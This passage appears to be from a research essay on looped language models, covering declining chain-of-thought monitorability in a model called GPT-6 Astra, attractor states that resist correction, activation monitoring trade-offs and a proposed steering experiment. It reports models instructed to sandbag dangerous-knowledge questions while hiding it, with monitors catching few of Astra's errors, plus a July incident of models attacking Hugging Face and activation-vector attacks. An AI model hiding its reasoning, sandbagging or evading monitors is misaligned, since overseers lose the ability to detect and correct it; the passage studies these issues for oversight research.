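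The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had a second model try to infer what Astra had done from its written reasoning, its actions or both. When given only the written reasoning, this monitor generally did worse on Astra than on Sol, mainly because Astra wrote less and left out more of the evidence. Much of the gap closed when Astra wrote at length. When given only the actions, the monitor did better on Astra than on Sol.

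Astra can also solve longer problems without written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that, without it, Astra could solve competition maths problems 30.9 minutes long in 50% of attempts, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol, although Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

When Astra does write, it has more control over the text than Sol does. Given a rule for its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases where the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, against 16.1% for Sol. OpenAI also told both models to deliberately fail questions about dangerous knowledge and hide that they were doing so. A monitor that read the reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors and nearly all of Sol's. But Astra could not hide reasoning that it needed to write down. When it had to solve a hard maths problem secretly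 during a coding task, a monitor with full access always noticed.

It is unclear how much of this decline comes from looping. OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes to the architecture do not explain Astra's greater control over its written reasoning. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) says monitoring is getting harder for other reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, they are better at manipulating their own reasoning, and stronger pretraining lets them do more without writing. However, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that some architectural changes also improve reasoning without written text, so architecture could still contribute to the decline by letting models do more of their reasoning silently.

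### The critics and OpenAI's replies

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. He was most worried that developers would add more loops until models reasoned almost entirely in their hidden states. Greenblatt had helped investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face, and the investigators relied heavily on the models' written reasoning. Several experts told Kahn they feared the precedent more than Astra itself.

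Researchers from OpenAI and its main competitors had already discussed this risk in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which called the ability to read a model's reasoning a fragile opportunity and asked developers to take it into account when they design models. Pachocki agrees that this ability is fragile and getting weaker. He said he had published the depth figure to prevent confused reporting from starting a race towards models nobody can monitor.

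Achiam argued that legible reasoning was always too fragile to rely on for long-term safety, and that developers need methods that go well beyond it. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that developers shouldn't break a useful method early just because it will eventually fail, especially without a replacement. Achiam's argument supports developing other methods, but it does not show that giving up legible reasoning would be harmless. The need for alternatives goes beyond Astra, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

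These results concern how visible Astra's reasoning is, so they are not evidence that it has attractors. The tests varied Astra's instructions and what the monitor could read, but they did not perturb its hidden states to see whether they returned. A model can be easy or hard to steer whether or not anyone can read its reasoning. If Astra runs only a few loops per token, its state may not have time to settle into an attractor.

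Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* gives a way to estimate how much step-by-step thinking a model can do without writing it down. Redwood also wants companies to disclose how much of this thinking their architectures allow. Outsiders would then know how much hidden computation is possible, but they would need separate tests to find out whether its results resist correction.

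### Matching the correction to the cause

A correction that works on one kind of stable state can fail on another. The table shows which remedies researchers have tested in at least one system and which are only inferred from theory.

| Why the answer persists | Tested | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| The input sets a single fixed point | Replace the prompt between loops (Huginn) | Push at every loop until the model gives its answer |
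| The state has settled on one of several attractors | Act in the first few steps, restart, or push in a well-chosen direction (HRM and TRM) | Do the same in a looped language model |
| Later loops derive the answer again | Hold the change through the remaining loops (Ouro) | Also change the facts from which the model derives the answer |
| The state lies on a line attractor | Push along the line (mice) | Do the same in a looped language model |

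When the prompt determines the answer, the simplest correction is to change the prompt, as Huginn's quick response to replaced prompts suggests. Someone who can't change it has to keep pushing the state away from its fixed point, and the faster the state returns, the harder they have to push. If each loop leaves a fraction *λ* of any displacement, holding the state at a distance *D* from the fixed point takes a push of about (1 − *λ*)*D* per loop, which is 0.1*D* when *λ* is 0.9 and 0.8*D* when *λ* is 0.2. In Huginn, the push would also have to continue at each new token, because the model restarts its state there.

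If a model has rival attractors, correcting the prompt may not be enough. TRM's settled wrong grids persisted even when researchers added a correct digit to the puzzle. Acting early is more promising, since TRM's chance of recovery after a push dropped sharply within two steps. Restarting discards the work done so far, but it avoids the need to dislodge the settled state. HRM solved many of its failed puzzles this way. In a language model, a restart would also have to remove any text that states the old answer, or the model would read it again.

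To correct a mistake by pushing the state out of its basin, an overseer needs a direction that leads to a better answer. In TRM, researchers used the known solution to find such directions. An overseer who already knows the solution could usually just supply it, so this method is probably more useful for studying basins than for correcting mistakes.

Researchers had more success changing Ouro's answers to some kinds of question when they held the change through the loops that might otherwise derive the old answer again. Also changing the facts behind the answer might help more, because later loops would have less to rebuild the old answer from. Sustained steering can still fail if the question remains in the text. Llama-3.3-70B occasionally returned to its task while researchers were still steering it.

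On a line attractor, a small push along the line lasts, so repeated pushes add up. A push of 0.1 at each of 32 loops would move the state by 3.2. A steering strength chosen for a state that returns after each push could therefore badly overshoot on a line attractor. The experiments on Huginn and Ouro did not test for line attractors.

These remedies all apply while a model runs. Retraining changes the update *F* itself, so it can remove an attractor that no practical push would dislodge. An attractor in the hidden state may make a particular run hard to correct before the model acts, but it doesn't make the model impossible to correct.

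### Stability protects good and bad states alike

Developers have good reasons to want stable states. A model that returns to its answer after a small disturbance is less sensitive to noise, and one that returns to a safe goal is harder to tamper with. Without that stability, an attacker with access to a model's activations could add a vector that makes it comply with harmful requests.

The same stability can make errors and bad goals harder to correct. TRM resisted misleading digits once it had a correct grid, but it also resisted correct digits once it had settled on a wrong grid.

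This symmetry follows from the form of the update. If someone adds a push *p* to the state *h*, the next state is

$$F(h+p,\,x).$$

In the formula, the result depends on the size and direction of *p*, not on who added it or why, so a developer and an attacker who add the same vector to the same state get the same result.

But good and bad states need not be equally stable. Training can widen the basins of correct answers, as it did for some maze solvers, and it can remove wrong attractors. Developers can check which answers to a maze or a Sudoku are correct, but they would have to decide which goals to protect. If they chose badly, the wider basin would make their mistake harder to undo.

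Models can treat well-meant and hostile instructions differently when they arrive as text, because text can come with information about its source. Developers train models to prioritise the developers' instructions over a user's and to ignore commands planted in web pages or files. In OpenAI's tests of planted commands, the model's defences succeeded 99.79% of the time with Astra, up from 96.23%. A vector added to a hidden state normally comes with no information about its source.

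Developers could reserve a special input for corrections and control who can use it. Ceni and colleagues proved that strong enough inputs leave only one stable response in the networks they studied. Such an input could override a settled state that ordinary inputs and small pushes could not change. Extending this result to looped language models is only an inference. Anyone who gained access to the input could also override settled states, and a strong input may disrupt the computation, as it did in *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners*.

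### What a monitor gains and loses

If written reasoning becomes less informative, developers will have to rely more on activation monitoring, which reads hidden states directly. Pachocki named it as one option in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), along with training models to write out more of their reasoning.

Researchers disagree about how soon activation monitoring will be good enough. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon predicted that, within a year, monitors based on a model's internals would be at least as good as those that read its written reasoning. Greenblatt doubted this, and thought such monitors might do better within a year only because written reasoning had lost nearly all its value.

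A recurrent model's state would be easier to monitor once it settles, because a monitor could read the same state on each loop and average out the errors in its readings. But by the time the readings are reliable, the state may be much harder to change.

The one-unit network with *w* = 2 illustrates the trade-off. Suppose its state starts at +0.05, and a monitor uses the sign of the state to predict whether it will end up positive or negative. Each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2.

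| Updates completed | One-off push needed to flip the outcome | Readings with the correct sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 69% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 84% |
| 3 | 0.37 | 97% |
| 4 | 0.63 | 99.9% |
| 7 | 0.95 | nearly 100% |

After three updates, the monitor is right 97% of the time and a correction takes about 40% of the push it would need at the end, so waiting for the state to settle gains little accuracy and makes correction much harder. It is unknown whether large models can also be monitored accurately and corrected more easily before they settle. The grid-world agent that Okcu and colleagues studied often changed its preferred move before settling, so a monitor that acted on early readings would have raised many false alarms.

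A late warning can still be useful if people can respond without changing the model's hidden state. For example, the system that monitors Astra inside OpenAI alerts people who can stop its work. Stopping a run prevents further actions however stable the hidden state is, and a restart can begin from a different state. Late warnings are a bigger problem when someone wants to correct a run without interrupting it, or when a single action could do the damage.

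Monitors also shouldn't treat settling as a sign that an answer is correct, since some of the puzzle solvers settled on wrong ones.

### An experiment on flip thresholds

The right remedy depends on the mechanism, and an experiment on an open model such as Huginn could distinguish several possible mechanisms. Huginn is suitable because it can run for many loops without losing accuracy. The experiment would measure the model's flip threshold, the smallest push that changes its final answer, at different points in a run.

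Researchers would start with sets of three prompts that have the same number of tokens and differ in one word. For example, "The bat in the cave is a kind of" points to an animal, and "The bat in the stadium is a kind of" points to sports equipment. "The bat in the photo is a kind of" leaves both answers open. Suppose Huginn completes the open prompt with an animal. Let *h*ₜ be its state on that prompt after *t* loops, and *g*ₜ its state on the stadium prompt after the same number. The push is then

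$$p = \alpha\,(g_t - h_t),$$

which the researchers add at every token position, so that no untouched token can restore the original answer. At *α* = 0 nothing changes, and at *α* = 1 the push replaces the whole state with the one from the stadium prompt. The open prompt stays in place throughout.

For one-off pushes, they could try 12 values of *α* at each of loops 2, 4, 8, 16 and 24, and run the model for 32 more loops after each push. They should test all 12 values even after one succeeds, because a stronger push can work less well, as it did in Ouro. For sustained pushes, they would add the same vector at every loop for 32 loops and record the answer. They would then remove the push and run the model for another 32 loops to see whether the original answer returned.

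To test for hysteresis, researchers would strengthen a sustained push in small steps until the answer flipped, then weaken and reverse it until the answer flipped back. Each step would start from the final state of the previous one. Repeating the test with smaller steps and longer waits would show whether any gap between the two flips was only lag.

The experiment also needs controls. The researchers should compare each push with 20 others of the same length, some random and some based on the difference between the states for two unrelated prompts. Only a change to the rival answer should count as a flip. They should also apply each sustained push to fresh runs that start from noise, to see whether the outcome depends on the run's history.

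With 200 sets of prompts, the one-off pushes and their random controls would take 200 × 5 × 12 × 21 = 252,000 runs, each producing a single token. A flip rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points.

The main mechanisms predict different results:

| Mechanism | One-off push, then 32 more loops | After a sustained push ends |
|---|---|---|
| Input-set fixed point | No lasting flip, even at *α* = 1 | The original answer returns |
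| Rival attractors | The threshold rises as the state settles, then levels off | The rival answer remains if the push was strong enough |
| Line attractor | The original answer's lead changes gradually with *α* | The state stays where the push left it |

Repeating the one-off pushes with a fixed stopping point, such as loop 32, would show what matters in normal use. If the input sets the fixed point, later pushes should work better because they have less time to fade. For example, if 80% of a push remains after each loop, then to have the same effect, a push made 16 loops before the end must be about 28 times as large as one made one loop before the end. If there are rival attractors, it should become harder to change the outcome with a later push, because the state moves deeper into its basin.

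This experiment could test commitments to answers, but not to goals that last through a long task. Simple prompts might each have only one stable answer, even if harder problems have several. Ouro would be a useful comparison because it lacks input injection. But it loses accuracy over long runs, so if its answer changed long after a push, the push might not be the cause.
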